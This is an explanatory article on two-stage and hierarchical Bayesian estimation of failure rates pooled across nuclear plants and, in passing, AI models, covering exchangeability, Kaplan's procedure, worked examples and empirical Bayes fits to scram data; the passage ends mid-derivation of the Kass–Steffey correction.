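# Two-stage and hierarchical Bayes for pooling failure data across plants or AI models

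## Failure counts, populations of units and exchangeability

Hierarchical Bayesian methods estimate the failure rates of many similar units together, so that the records of the others inform the estimate for a unit with little data. Nuclear risk analysts developed one version, the two-stage procedure, in the early 1980s because a single plant seldom has enough failures to support an estimate by itself. Clinical statisticians use closely related mathematics to incorporate data from control patients in past trials, and researchers applied it to evaluations of AI models in 2025 and 2026.

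Suppose an emergency pump at a plant has run for 4,000 hours without failing. The plant's probabilistic risk assessment still needs a failure rate for it. The assessment lists the combinations of equipment failures and human errors that could lead to an accident, such as reactor core damage. Analysts give each event a frequency or a probability and combine these to estimate how often the accident will happen. The obvious estimate of the pump's failure rate, failures divided by hours, is zero, which is implausibly low and would give a frequency of zero to every accident sequence in which the pump stops running.

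### Counting failures

Call anything that has its own failure rate a unit: a plant, a clinical trial, an AI model or a developer. Its exposure is the operating time, or the number of demands or attempts, over which someone counted its failures. If failures arrive independently and at a constant rate λ per hour, the number X in T hours follows the Poisson distribution:

P(X = x | λ) = (λT)^x e^(−λT) / x!

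For x = 0 this is e^(−λT), which shows that the pump's failure-free record is only weak evidence of a low failure rate. A pump that fails once per 100,000 hours has a 96% chance of running 4,000 hours without a failure, and one that fails ten times as often has a 67% chance. The probability drops to 5% only at a rate of about 75 per 100,000 hours.

Other equipment stands idle and fails, if it fails, when called on. A standby diesel generator either starts or does not. Exposure is then a number of demands n, the failure rate is a probability p per demand, and the count follows the binomial distribution:

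P(X = x | p) = [n! / (x! (n − x)!)] p^x (1 − p)^(n − x)

A Bayesian analyst spreads probability over the possible values of the rate before seeing the unit's own data, then multiplies this prior distribution by one of these formulas to get the posterior distribution. For Poisson counts, the convenient prior is the gamma distribution, with density proportional to λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ) and mean α/β. Multiplying by the Poisson formula only adds to the exponents, so x failures in T hours turn a gamma(α, β) prior into a gamma(α + x, β + T) posterior. The prior works like a record of α earlier failures in β hours. For demands, the convenient prior is the beta distribution, and x failures in n demands turn a beta(a, b) prior into a beta(a + x, b + n − x) posterior, with mean (a + x)/(a + b + n). Statisticians call these priors conjugate because the posterior has the same form as the prior.

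For the pump, with a prior picked for illustration:

- Prior: α = 1, β = 16,000 hours, mean 1/16,000, or 6.25 failures per 100,000 hours.
- After 0 failures in 4,000 hours: α = 1, β = 20,000 hours, mean 1/20,000, or 5.0 per 100,000 hours.

The estimate is no longer zero, but four-fifths of the hours behind it come from the prior rather than the plant's record. With a record this short, the estimate depends almost entirely on the prior's values of 1 and 16,000, and the natural source for those values is data from the other plants.

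### Separate estimates, complete pooling and partial pooling

*Two-stage Bayesian models* (Bunea, Charitos and colleagues, 2003) checks the software of ZEDB, the German nuclear reliability database, against several small data sets. One set covers twelve plants with 24,000 hours each. One plant had seven failures, another had three, three plants had two each, two had one each, and five had none.

An analyst could estimate each plant's failure rate separately by dividing its failures by its operating hours. Five plants then get a rate of zero and the worst gets 29.2 per 100,000 hours. Alternatively, the analyst could combine all the records, which is called complete pooling. With 18 failures in 288,000 hours, every plant then gets a rate of 6.25 per 100,000 hours. This avoids the zeros but fits the data badly, because the plants' underlying rates almost certainly differ. At the common rate,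 a plant would have 1.5 failures on average, and the chance of seven or more at a given plant is below one in a thousand. Even among twelve plants, a count that high would occur in only about one in ninety such data sets. The twelve counts also have a variance of 4.1, whereas a Poisson distribution with mean 1.5 has a variance of 1.5.

Partial pooling lies between these. The analyst uses a distribution to describe how rates vary from plant to plant, takes it as the prior for each plant, and updates it with that plant's count. The gamma(1, 16,000) prior from the pump example happens to have the pooled rate as its mean, so it can stand in for the fitted distribution here. The rates below are in failures per 100,000 hours.

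| Record of the plant | Separate | Complete pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 24,000 hours | 0 | 6.25 | 2.5 |
| 2 failures in 24,000 hours | 8.3 | 6.25 | 7.5 |
| 7 failures in 24,000 hours | 29.2 | 6.25 | 20.0 |
| 0 failures in 4,000 hours | 0 | 6.25 | 5.0 |

Each partially pooled estimate sits between the plant's raw rate and the population mean. This pull towards the mean is shrinkage, and its strength follows from a short formula. The posterior mean is

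w × (x/T) + (1 − w) × (α/β), with w = T/(T + β)

so a plant with 24,000 hours gets a weight of 0.6 on its own record and the pump with 4,000 hours gets 0.2. Write m for the mean of the population and v for its variance. For a gamma distribution β = m/v, and the weight becomes w = v/(v + m/T). The term m/T is the average sampling variance of a raw rate, the scatter that luck alone would produce. If the plants barely differ, v is close to zero, w goes to zero and the result is complete pooling. If they differ enormously, w goes to one and each plant is on its own. Bernardo (1996), in *The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications*, derives a weight of the same form for normally distributed measurements, with the number of observations in the place of hours.

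In a hierarchical model, the variation among units determines how much to pool, so the analyst does not have to decide in advance whether pooling is legitimate. Gelman (2022), in *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling*, recalls that statisticians once treated pooling as a big step that needed special justification. He uses the hierarchical model to explain Stein and James's famous proof that shrinkage lowers the mean squared error of a set of estimates even when the quantities are unrelated. Gelman points out that unrelated quantities will usually lie far apart, so the estimated variance is large and the estimates shrink very little. If the quantities happen to lie close together, that is useful information.

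### Variability between plants and uncertainty about one plant

The distribution of true failure rates across the units is called the population variability distribution, and its parameters, here α and β, are the hyperparameters. Its width measures how much the rates differ between units. This is easily confused with uncertainty about a particular plant's rate, partly because both appear as a spread of values for λ.

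Under the illustrative gamma distribution, the middle 90% of plants have failure rates between 0.3 and 18.7 per 100,000 hours. This spread reflects real differences in equipment, maintenance and other factors, and would remain however long the plants ran. For a plant with no failures in 24,000 hours, the middle 90% of the posterior runs from 0.13 to 7.5 per 100,000 hours. This range reflects the analyst's uncertainty about that plant's fixed rate, and it narrows as operating hours accumulate. A plant that has not yet started up has no operating data, so the analyst's uncertainty about its rate is at least as wide as the spread across the population.

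The hyperparameters are also uncertain, and longer records remove only part of that uncertainty. Bunea and colleagues observe that as exposure grows, each plant's raw rate converges on its true rate, but the number of plants stays the same. Twelve plants whose rates are known exactly are still only twelve draws from the population. They conclude that with about ten plants, the data never overwhelm the hyperprior, the prior distribution the analyst places on the hyperparameters.

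### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

What entitles an analyst to treat a list of plants as draws from a population at all? No one drew them from anything. The usual justification is a symmetry in the analyst's own beliefs. Units are exchangeable when relabelling them would not change what the analyst believes about their failure rates. In Bernardo's notation, for quantities x₁, …, xₙ and every reordering π of the labels,

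p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x_π(1), …, x_π(n))

Independent draws from one known distribution are always exchangeable. Exchangeable quantities can also be dependent, and pooling requires this dependence because its purpose is to learn about one quantity from the others.

Bruno de Finetti's representation theorem connects the symmetry to the familiar apparatus of parameters and priors. Take the starts of a single diesel generator, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and suppose the analyst regards them as exchangeable: five failures in a hundred demands mean the same whatever order they came in. If that judgement extends to a sequence of any length, there must be a distribution F such that

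P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p^s (1 − p)^(n − s) dF(p)

where s is the number of failures and the integral runs from 0 to 1. In words, as Poirier (2010) puts it in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, exchangeable beliefs of this kind are mixtures of independent coin-tossing experiments. It is as though someone picked one coin from a bag of unevenly weighted coins and then tossed that coin n times. The weight of the coin is p, the long-run fraction of failures, and F is the analyst's prior for it. An analyst who agreed only that the order carries no information has ended up with a binomial model and a prior.

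The same reasoning applies one level up. Suppose the analyst also regards the rates of the m plants as exchangeable. Then, with φ for the hyperparameters,

p(λ₁, …, λₘ) = ∫ p(λ₁ | φ) × … × p(λₘ | φ) p(φ) dφ

Here p(λ | φ) is the population variability distribution and p(φ) is the hyperprior. If the events at a plant are exchangeable, we can model them with a single failure rate for that plant, and if the plants are exchangeable, we can model their rates as draws from a common population. The rates are exchangeable but the raw counts usually are not, because we expect more failures at a plant with 20,000 hours on record than at one with 2,000.

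Bernardo calls this an existence theorem. Exchangeability alone does not determine the shape of the population distribution, gamma or otherwise, or the hyperprior. Analysts have to choose both on other grounds, and much of the later argument over these methods concerns those choices.

The theorem also requires a sequence that could continue forever. Orbanz's *Exchangeability* gives a counterexample for short sequences. Suppose exactly one of two outcomes is a failure, and either order is equally likely. The pair is exchangeable because swapping the outcomes doesn't change their joint distribution. Two failures and two successes must both have probability zero. But in a mixture of coin tosses with failure probability p, the chance of two failures is the average of p², which is zero only if p is certain to be 0, and the chance of two successes is the average of (1 − p)², which is zero only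 if p is certain to be 1. No distribution F for p can satisfy both conditions. A fleet of reactors is also finite, so the analyst has to treat its members as part of a much longer run of plants that might have existed, which is a mild assumption for a dozen plants of ordinary design.

### Two conditional independence assumptions

To calculate with the two-level model, analysts need to say exactly how information can pass between units. Bunea and colleagues write down two assumptions:

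- Given the hyperparameters, a unit's failure rate is independent of the other units' rates and counts.
- Given its own failure rate, a unit's count is independent of the hyperparameters and of the other units' rates and counts.

From these and Bayes' theorem they derive the posterior distribution for the plant of interest, plant 0, given its own count and those of plants 1 to n:

p(λ₀ | x₀, …, xₙ) ∝ P(x₀ | λ₀) ∫ p(λ₀ | φ) L₁(φ) × … × Lₙ(φ) p(φ) dφ

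where Lᵢ(φ) = ∫ P(xᵢ | λᵢ) p(λᵢ | φ) dλᵢ

Lᵢ(φ) is the probability of plant i's count given hyperparameters φ. The product of these factors is larger for values of φ that make the other plants' counts more likely. The outer integral averages the candidate populations, weighted by this product and the hyperprior, to give a prior for plant 0. Plant 0's own count then enters through P(x₀ | λ₀).

The other plants' data therefore affect the estimate for plant 0 only through the hyperparameters φ. Bunea and colleagues note that if the analyst knew φ for certain, those data would have no influence on plant 0. In the pump example, once the prior was fixed at gamma(1, 16,000), the pump's estimate would have stayed at 5.0 whether a neighbouring plant had no failures or seven.

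The rates are independent only given φ. While φ is unknown, high rates at eleven plants are a reason to expect a high rate at the twelfth. If an analyst also assumed unconditional independence, the hyperparameters would have no bearing on the rates, and Bunea and colleagues say this would make the two-stage model "quite senseless".

Either assumption can fail in practice. If two plants bought pumps from the same faulty batch, their failure rates will be more alike than those of two plants taken at random from the fleet, so one plant's rate gives information about the other's even when φ is known. AI models with a common ancestor raise the same difficulty. If a single grid disturbance causes failures at two plants, their counts will be correlated even when both rates are known.

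### A judgement that new knowledge can end

Exchangeability describes what the analyst knows, so two analysts with different information about the same fleet can reasonably disagree about it. The failure rates of twelve plants can differ a hundredfold and still be exchangeable, as long as the analyst has no idea beforehand which plants have the high rates. People often mistake exchangeability for the stronger claim that the units are alike. Gelman gives the example of Oscar Kempthorne, a respected statistician who asked in 1972 whether an exchangeable prior for schools was "practically realistic" when everybody knew that schools differed widely. Gelman thinks Kempthorne was right that subject knowledge matters but wrong to think that exchangeable meant identical.

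*BDA3 Chapter 5 Exercise 6* uses the divorce rates of eight American states to show how exchangeability depends on what is known about the labels. The student learns that Utah and Nevada are among the eight but not which figures belong to them. Before any figures are seen, the eight rates are still exchangeable, because each is equally likely to be Nevada's, although a sensible population distribution should now allow for an extreme value or two. If the student then learns that the eighth state is Nevada, where Americans went for decades to get a quick divorce, the rates are no longer exchangeable, and the average of the other seven would be a poor prediction of Nevada's. Similarly, if new plants are known for high rates of scrams (emergency shutdowns), the scram rates in a fleet are no longer exchangeable once a risk analyst learns that a particular plant is newly licensed.

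The usual response is to put the new knowledge into the model. Bernardo describes a drug trial with several doses and with men and women from different ethnic groups. Exchangeability is implausible for the patients as a whole, but often reasonable within each combination of dose, sex and ethnic group. Gelman would add the past records of Kempthorne's schools as a covariate, a known property that helps explain the rate. Then only the part of each rate that the covariate leaves unexplained has to be exchangeable. He suggests a mixture of several populations when some units resemble each other and the rest are very different.

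This works for differences the analyst has thought of. In the comments under Gelman's post, one reader objected that an exchangeable model cannot capture structure nobody suspected before seeing the data, because adopting the model means agreeing in advance to ignore the order of the observations. The objection seems right, and it matters for plants. Suppose the seven-failure plant in the German data turned out to be the oldest of the twelve, and the five with no failures the newest. A model that treats the plants as exchangeable could not represent that pattern, however much data was added. An analyst would have to notice the pattern and replace the model with one that includes age.

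## Kaplan's two-stage procedure, 1980 to 1983

The gamma(1, 16,000) prior for the pump was only an illustration. In 1980, a risk analyst who needed a real prior would have looked in the published literature. In *Data Specialization for Plant Specific Risk Studies*, Apostolakis, Kaplan and colleagues (1980) describe how the analyst first turns published information about a component into a generic distribution, which is not specific to any plant. The analyst takes this distribution as the prior, updates it with the plant's own failures and hours using Bayes' theorem, and uses the posterior in that plant's risk assessment.

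Suppose a handbook puts the failure rate of a type of pump at 3 per 100,000 hours, with a range from 0.3 to 30. An analyst could represent this with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the range covers the middle 90% of the distribution, the median is 3 and σ is 1.4. The mean is 8.0, well above the median, because a lognormal has a long upper tail.

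A prior for one plant should reflect how much failure rates differ between plants, but a published range may reflect only uncertainty about the industry average. Suppose the handbook figure comes from 100 failures in a million pump-hours. The average is then 10 per 100,000 hours, known to within about 10%, and a gamma(100, 1,000,000) distribution describes that uncertainty. Now take a pump with 5 failures in 2,000 hours, a raw rate of 250 per 100,000 hours. With the handbook distribution as its prior, its posterior mean is 105/1,002,000, or 10.5 per 100,000 hours, so the five failures barely change the estimate. A gamma(1, 10,000) prior has the same mean but allows for large differences between plants, and the posterior mean becomes 6/12,000, or 50 per 100,000 hours.

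### Using Bayes' theorem twice

Kaplan (1983), in *On a Two-Stage Bayesian Procedure for Determining Failure Rates from Experiential Data*, derived the generic distribution from failure records instead. He used Bayes' theorem first to obtain that distribution and then to specialise it to the machine in question. Stan Kaplan was a consultant at Pickard, Lowe and Garrick, where he worked on methods for probabilistic risk assessment. In the month the article appeared, he gave evidence for the owners of the Indian Point reactors in New York State, in *Licensees' Testimony of Stanley Kaplan on Board Question 1.2* (1983).

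According to Bunea and colleagues, Kaplan combined a lognormal population variability distribution with Poisson counts. Nobody knows the right μ and σ for the population, so the analyst considers many possible pairs. On a grid, the procedure runs as follows:

1. List candidate populations. Twenty values of μ and ten of σ, for example, give 200 candidate lognormal curves.
2. Give each candidate j a prior weight wⱼ, with the weights adding up to 1. These weights are the hyperprior.
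3. For each candidate, calculate the probability of every other plant's count, and multiply these probabilities together to get Lⱼ.
4. Multiply each prior weight by Lⱼ and rescale so that the new weights add up to 1. This is the first use of Bayes' theorem.
5. Average the candidate curves, using the new weights. The result is the generic distribution.
6. Multiply the averaged curve by the Poisson probability of the count at the plant of interest, and rescale it to have a total area of 1. This is the second use of Bayes' theorem.

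In symbols, the new weights and the averaged curve are

wⱼ′ = wⱼLⱼ / (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + …)

g(λ) = w₁′ p(λ | φ₁) + w₂′ p(λ | φ₂) + …

where φⱼ stands for the pair of hyperparameters of candidate j. The averaged curve g is also the predictive distribution for a new unit: it describes the failure rate of a plant from the same population that has yet to run.

A grid suits Kaplan's general approach to calculation. In *On the Method of Discrete Probability Distributions in Risk and Reliability Calculations* (Kaplan, 1981), he had argued that practical calculations always require discretization or truncation somewhere, and he proposed a numerical method based on this. Step 3 requires discretization when the candidates are lognormal. The probability of a plant's count under a candidate is an average of Poisson probabilities over all the rates the candidate allows. For a lognormal, this average has no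 simple formula, so a computer has to sum it over a fine grid of rates.

The German ZEDB database later adopted Kaplan's lognormal version, and Bunea and colleagues checked its software by writing their own from public information. For the plant of interest in the set of twelve plants, the two programs gave medians of 5.9 and 6.1 failures per 100,000 hours and 95th percentiles of 14.4 and 12.2. They agreed less well on a set of three plants with one failure in 17,000 hours between them, where the 5th percentiles were 1.1 and 2.4 and the 95th percentiles were 34 and 25. An analyst can therefore reproduce the median fairly easily, but the outer percentiles depend more on numerical choices when there are few data.

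The Poisson formula also assumes that each plant's rate stays constant over time. *A Two-Stage Bayesian Procedure for Failure Count Data* (da Cunha, 2025) develops a version for rates that change.

### A worked example with two candidate populations

Two candidate populations are enough to show every step, and the sums can be done by hand if gamma curves replace Kaplan's lognormals. The low-rate population is gamma(1, 10,000 hours), with a mean of 10 failures per 100,000 hours, and the high-rate population is gamma(1, 1,000 hours), with a mean of 100. Each starts with a weight of one half. Three other plants have had no failures in 4,000 hours, one failure in 5,000 hours and no failures in 6,000 hours.

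For a gamma population, the average over rates in step 3 has an exact answer, the negative binomial distribution. Gribok, Agarwal and Yadav (2018), in *Performance of Empirical Bayes Estimation Techniques Used in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, use it for pump and compressor failures at American plants:

P(x | α, β) = [Γ(α + x) / (x! Γ(α))] × [β/(β + T)]^α × [T/(β + T)]^x

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-whole numbers. When α = 1, the first bracket equals 1 and only simple fractions remain.

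| Record of the other plant | Probability if the population is low-rate | Probability if the population is high-rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 4,000 hours | 10/14 = 0.714 | 1/5 = 0.200 |
| 1 failure in 5,000 hours | 10/15 × 5/15 = 0.222 | 1/6 × 5/6 = 0.139 |
| 0 failures in 6,000 hours | 10/16 = 0.625 | 1/7 = 0.143 |
| All three records | 0.0992 | 0.00397 |

The three records together are 25 times as probable under the low-rate population as under the other. Since the prior weights were equal, the new weights are 25/26 for the low-rate population and 1/26 for the other. Most of the difference comes from the two plants without failures. The record with one failure is only 1.6 times as probable under the low-rate population, because a single failure in 5,000 hours is not very surprising under either.

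The averaged curve has a mean of

25/26 × 10 + 1/26 × 100 = 13.5 failures per 100,000 hours

or 1.35 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. Although the high-rate population has less than 4% of the weight, it contributes more than a quarter of this mean. It also accounts for nearly all of the upper tail. Under the low-rate population alone, the chance that a new plant has a rate above 100 per 100,000 hours is 0.0045%. Under the averaged curve it is 1.4%, about 300 times as high. In a risk assessment that difference could matter more than the shift in the mean.

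Suppose now that the plant of interest has run for 2,000 hours without a failure. The Poisson probability of this is e^(−2,000λ), and the averaged curve is

g(λ) = 25/26 × 10,000 e^(−10,000λ) + 1/26 × 1,000 e^(−1,000λ)

Multiplying the two gives

25/26 × 10,000 e^(−12,000λ) + 1/26 × 1,000 e^(−3,000λ)

The areas under the two terms are 25/26 × 10/12 and 1/26 × 1/3, a ratio of 62.5 to 1. After rescaling, the posterior is a mixture of a gamma(1, 12,000) curve with weight 62.5/63.5 and a gamma(1, 3,000) curve with weight 1/63.5. The means of those curves are 8.3 and 33.3 per 100,000 hours, so the posterior mean is

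62.5/63.5 × 8.3 + 1/63.5 × 33.3 = 8.7 failures per 100,000 hours

or 8.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

The result depends on which candidate populations the analyst lists, because an omitted population has zero weight whatever the data show. The three other plants had one failure in 15,000 hours altogether. Their records would have had a probability of 0.106 under a gamma(1, 15,000) population, slightly higher than under either candidate. Adding that population with an equal prior weight lowers the mean of the averaged curve from 13.5 to 10.0. The result also depends on the prior weights. If the starting odds had been 10 to 1 in favour of the high-rate population, its weight after the first stage would have been 2/7, and the mean of the averaged curve would have been 36. A fine grid of candidates over a wide range solves the problem of omissions, but the analyst still has to choose the prior weights,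 and analysts later disagreed about how to do so.

These choices matter less as the plant of interest accumulates its own operating hours. Before it runs, the two original candidates give mean rates of 10 and 100. After 20,000 hours without a failure, they give 3.3 and 4.8.

Bunea, Cooke and colleagues (2003), in *A non-parametric two-stage Bayesian model using Dirichlet distribution*, found the same pattern with a different set of candidates. They divided the range of possible rates into four cells and put the hyperprior on the probabilities of the cells. In their example, four other plants have records ranging from 5 failures in 1,000 hours to 100 in 4,000, while the plant of interest has no failures. When that plant has run for 100 hours, including the other plants' data raises its posterior mean by 18%. At 1,000 hours the increase is about 5%, and at 10,000 hours it disappears. The exact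 figures may contain errors, since the printed 5th percentile in the last case is higher than the median. The trend still makes sense, because a long record leaves only a narrow range of plausible rates, and the averaged curve changes little within that range.

### Deriving the posterior from the joint distribution

The two conditional independence assumptions given earlier, one about the rates and one about the counts, justify building a prior from one set of plants and then updating it with data from another plant. Bunea and colleagues derive the procedure from these assumptions.

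The derivation starts from the joint distribution of all the quantities in the model: the counts x₀ to xₙ, the rates λ₀ to λₙ, and φ. Plant 0 is the plant of interest.

**Conditional probability.** The counts are known, so the posterior for λ₀ is proportional to its joint density with them:

p(λ₀ | x₀, …, xₙ) ∝ p(λ₀, x₀, …, xₙ)

**Total probability.** The other plants' rates and the hyperparameters are unknown, so the analyst integrates over all their possible values:

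p(λ₀, x₀, …, xₙ) = ∫ … ∫ p(x₀, …, xₙ, λ₀, …, λₙ, φ) dλ₁ … dλₙ dφ

**The product rule.** Any joint density can be split into successive conditional ones. The expression inside the integral equals

p(x₀, …, xₙ | λ₀, …, λₙ, φ) × p(λ₀, …, λₙ | φ) × p(φ)

**Independence of the counts.** Once its own rate is given, each count depends on nothing else. The first factor therefore becomes

P(x₀ | λ₀) × P(x₁ | λ₁) × … × P(xₙ | λₙ)

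**Independence of the rates.** Given φ, no rate carries information about another, and the second factor becomes

p(λ₀ | φ) × p(λ₁ | φ) × … × p(λₙ | φ)

**Rearranging the integrals.** The rate of another plant, λᵢ, now appears in just two places, P(xᵢ | λᵢ) and p(λᵢ | φ). The analyst can integrate over it separately, which gives Lᵢ(φ), the probability of plant i's count under population φ. What remains is

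p(λ₀ | x₀, …, xₙ) ∝ P(x₀ | λ₀) ∫ p(λ₀ | φ) L₁(φ) × … × Lₙ(φ) p(φ) dφ

This is the formula stated earlier. Dividing the right-hand side by the area under it gives a probability distribution. On a grid, the rearrangement only reorders a finite sum. With continuous hyperparameters, it relies on Fubini's theorem, which allows changing the order of integration when the integrals are finite.

Both of Kaplan's stages appear in the result. The integral, once rescaled, is the averaged curve g(λ₀) from the first stage, and the factor P(x₀ | λ₀) in front of it comes from the second use of Bayes' theorem. The stages are therefore successive steps in a calculation with a single statistical model. Bunea and colleagues make the same point in their Dirichlet paper, where they write that a two-stage model is "really nothing more than a joint distribution".

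Bunea and colleagues point out that any posterior with a different form must violate at least one of the derivation's independence assumptions, so anyone who proposes such a formula should be able to say which one.

### How the plant's own data change the weights

In the worked example, the weights moved from 25 to 1 after the first stage to 62.5 to 1 after the second. The second stage multiplies the whole averaged curve by the Poisson probability of the plant's record, and 2,000 failure-free hours are 2.5 times as probable under the low-rate population as under the high-rate one. The plant of interest belongs to the same population as the others, so its record is also evidence about that population.

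An analyst who updates each candidate curve separately but averages the results with the old weights will get the wrong mean. The error is small if the plant has had no failures, with a mean of 9.3 instead of 8.7, but it becomes serious when the plant's record is surprising. If the plant had 5 failures in 2,000 hours, that record would be about 410 times as probable under the high-rate population as under the low-rate one, which would turn odds of 25 to 1 against the high-rate population into odds of 16 to 1 in its favour. The correct posterior mean would be 191 failures per 100,000 hours. The old weights would give 56, because they are still based on odds of 25 to 1 that the plant belongs to the low-rate population.

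The opposite mistake is to include the plant of interest among the other plants in the first stage, and then use its data again to update the averaged curve. The formula then contains both L₀(φ) and P(x₀ | λ₀), so the same count enters twice. The result would be correct if the fleet contained one more plant with an identical record. The table compares the three calculations, with rates in failures per 100,000 hours.

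| Calculation | Mean after 0 failures in 2,000 hours | Chance that the rate exceeds 100, after 0 failures | Mean after 5 failures in 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's procedure | 8.7 | 0.079% | 191 |
| Candidate weights left at 25 to 1 | 9.3 | 0.19% | 56 |
| Plant's data used in both stages | 8.5 | 0.032% | 200 |

Double use barely changes the mean for the failure-free plant, but it cuts the chance of a very high rate by more than half because the plant's clean record counts twice as evidence against the high-rate population. The distortion is greatest when there are few other plants, since the imaginary duplicate makes up a large share of the evidence about the population. In a fleet of a hundred plants, it would usually be negligible.

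The plant's data should affect the candidate weights once, in the second stage. Bunea and colleagues object that empirical Bayes methods use the plant's data twice, first to help fit a single prior and then to update it.

### Deely and Lindley's version for statisticians

Two years before Kaplan's article, the statisticians John Deely and Dennis Lindley proposed the same kind of model in a paper titled *Bayes Empirical Bayes* (1981). Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the records of many similar units and then treat the estimate as if it were known. Deely and Lindley instead gave the parameters of the prior a distribution, so that uncertainty about the population carries through to the estimate for each unit. Their paper addressed a debate within statistics about what a Bayesian should do with data from related problems, while Kaplan wrote for engineers with a plant to assess.

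The connection is clearest if the posterior is written in another way. For any given φ, Bayes' theorem for the plant of interest says that

P(x₀ | λ₀) p(λ₀ | φ) = p(λ₀ | x₀, φ) L₀(φ)

Substituting this into Kaplan's formula gives

p(λ₀ | x₀, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(λ₀ | x₀, φ) p(φ | x₀, …, xₙ) dφ

Here the analyst uses all the plants, including plant 0, to weight the candidate populations, then updates each candidate curve with plant 0's count and averages the results using the same weights. This does not double count plant 0's data, because the analyst uses the count first to judge the population and then to judge the plant's rate within a given population. Double counting happens only if the analyst averages the curves before updating them, because the update then changes the weights a second time.

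This form is convenient when every plant needs an estimate. Kaplan's order of calculation requires a separate first stage for each plant, with that plant left out. In the example, the weights based on all four plants are 62.5 to 1, and they serve for the whole fleet:

| Record of the plant | Mean if low-rate | Mean if high-rate | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 2,000 hours | 8.3 | 33.3 | 8.7 |
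| 0 failures in 4,000 hours | 7.1 | 20.0 | 7.3 |
| 1 failure in 5,000 hours | 13.3 | 33.3 | 13.6 |
| 0 failures in 6,000 hours | 6.3 | 14.3 | 6.4 |

The figures are again in failures per 100,000 hours, and the 8.7 for the original plant of interest matches the two-stage result.

The low-rate population is favoured 62.5 to 1, and discarding the alternative would lower the posterior means for these four plants by only 2% to 5%. The effect on a new plant would be much larger, because it has no record of its own to rule out a high rate. Its mean would fall from 11.4 to 10.0, and its distribution would lose almost all of its upper tail. Keeping every candidate population guards against this, but with lognormal populations it requires numerical integration over a grid, whereas a single fitted gamma population needs only a few lines of arithmetic.

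## Empirical Bayes in the 1980s: fitting the population from the data

Parametric empirical Bayes replaces Kaplan's grid of candidate populations with a single population. The analyst picks a form for the population variability distribution, usually a gamma, fits its parameters, α and β, to the records of all the plants, and uses the fitted curve as the prior for each plant. A Los Alamos paper, *Predicting low-probability/high-consequence events* (1982), applied the idea to a hypothetical large dam. It used empirical Bayes to estimate the population curve and ordinary Bayesian updating to adapt that curve to the dam. Two years later the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a feasibility study for its own component data, Hill, Heger and Koen (1984), *The Application of Stein and Related Parametric Empirical Bayes Estimators*. The *Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic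 Risk Assessment* by Atwood, LaChance and colleagues (2003), which the NRC commissioned for its risk analysts, also covers the method.

### The probability of a count under a gamma population

The negative binomial formula from the worked example with two candidate populations comes from averaging the Poisson probability of a plant's count over the gamma distribution:

P(x | α, β) = ∫ [(λT)^x e^(−λT) / x!] × [β^α λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ) / Γ(α)] dλ

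Collecting the powers of λ gives

P(x | α, β) = [T^x β^α / (x! Γ(α))] ∫ λ^(α+x−1) e^(−(β+T)λ) dλ

The integral is the area under an unscaled gamma curve, Γ(α + x)/(β + T)^(α+x), and substituting it completes the formula. With m for the population mean and v for the population variance, as before, the count has mean mT and variance mT + vT². The mT term in the variance comes from chance, and the vT² term comes from differences between plants.

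Multiplying these probabilities over all the plants gives the likelihood of α and β. Its logarithm, apart from a constant, is

Σ [ln Γ(α + xᵢ) − ln Γ(α) + α ln β − (α + xᵢ) ln(β + Tᵢ)]

No formula gives the maximum directly, so a computer searches for it. At the maximum the slope in the β direction is zero, which means that

α/β = average over the plants of (αᵢ′/βᵢ′), where αᵢ′ = α + xᵢ and βᵢ′ = β + Tᵢ

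The right-hand side is the average of the plants' posterior means. Under a maximum likelihood fit, shrinkage therefore changes the estimates for individual plants but keeps their average equal to the population mean.

For the twelve German plants, the likelihood is highest at α = 0.955 and β = 15,280 hours, which happens to be close to the illustrative gamma(1, 16,000) prior. The fitted curve therefore gives almost the same estimates as before, with 2.4, 7.5 and 20.3 failures per 100,000 hours for plants with zero, two and seven failures. The twelve counts are 18 times as probable under the fitted population as under a single common rate.

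Failures on demand work the same way with a beta population. Averaging the binomial over a beta(a, b) distribution gives the beta-binomial:

P(x | a, b) = [n! / (x! (n − x)!)] × B(a + x, b + n − x) / B(a, b)

where B(a, b) = Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b).

### Unplanned shutdowns at 66 plants

The handbook's main example counts unplanned reactor shutdowns, or scrams, at American plants in 1984. The exposure is critical hours, the time during which a reactor sustains a chain reaction. The 66 plants had 361 scrams in total. Atwood and colleagues report a fitted gamma(1.39, 1.211) distribution for the scram rate, with time in thousands of critical hours. Its mean is 1.39/1.211 = 1.15 scrams per 1,000 hours, and its middle 90% lies between 0.12 and 3.1.

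The posterior mean for a plant with x scrams in T thousand critical hours is (1.39 + x)/(1.211 + T), so the plant's raw rate gets a weight of T/(T + 1.211) and the population mean gets the rest. Two plants with scram rates at opposite ends of the fleet's range show the effect. Callaway had 12 scrams in only 1,504 critical hours, while Oconee 2 had none in about 8,780, nearly the whole year. Rates in the table are per 1,000 critical hours.

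| Plant | Raw rate | Weight on own record | Posterior mean | Middle 90% of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Callaway | 7.98 | 0.55 | 4.93 | 2.9 to 7.3 |
| Oconee 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.139 | 0.014 to 0.37 |

Oconee 2 keeps a very low estimate because a full year without a scram is strong evidence of a low rate. Callaway's record covers about a sixth of that time, so its estimate moves almost halfway to the population mean. That may be too far, because Callaway was newly licensed and the fitted population ignores a plant's age. Even after shrinkage, Callaway's estimate of 4.93 is extreme, since only 0.6% of plants have a higher rate under the fitted gamma.

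### The Kass–Steffey correction

The intervals in the table treat α = 1.39 and β = 1.211 as exact. Hill and colleagues suggested widening the fitted distribution somewhat to allow for errors in the fit, especially when the data set is small. In 1989 the statisticians Robert Kass and Duane Steffey published a simple way to calculate this allowance.

It starts from a general rule about variances. If φ stands for the hyperparameters, a plant's full posterior variance is the average of its variance for given φ, plus the variance of its posterior mean as φ ranges over its plausible values. Empirical Bayes keeps the first part and drops the second. Kass and Steffey approximate the missing part from the slope of the posterior mean. If the analyst describes the gamma by its mean m and its shape α, the posterior mean is (α + x)/(α/m + T), and

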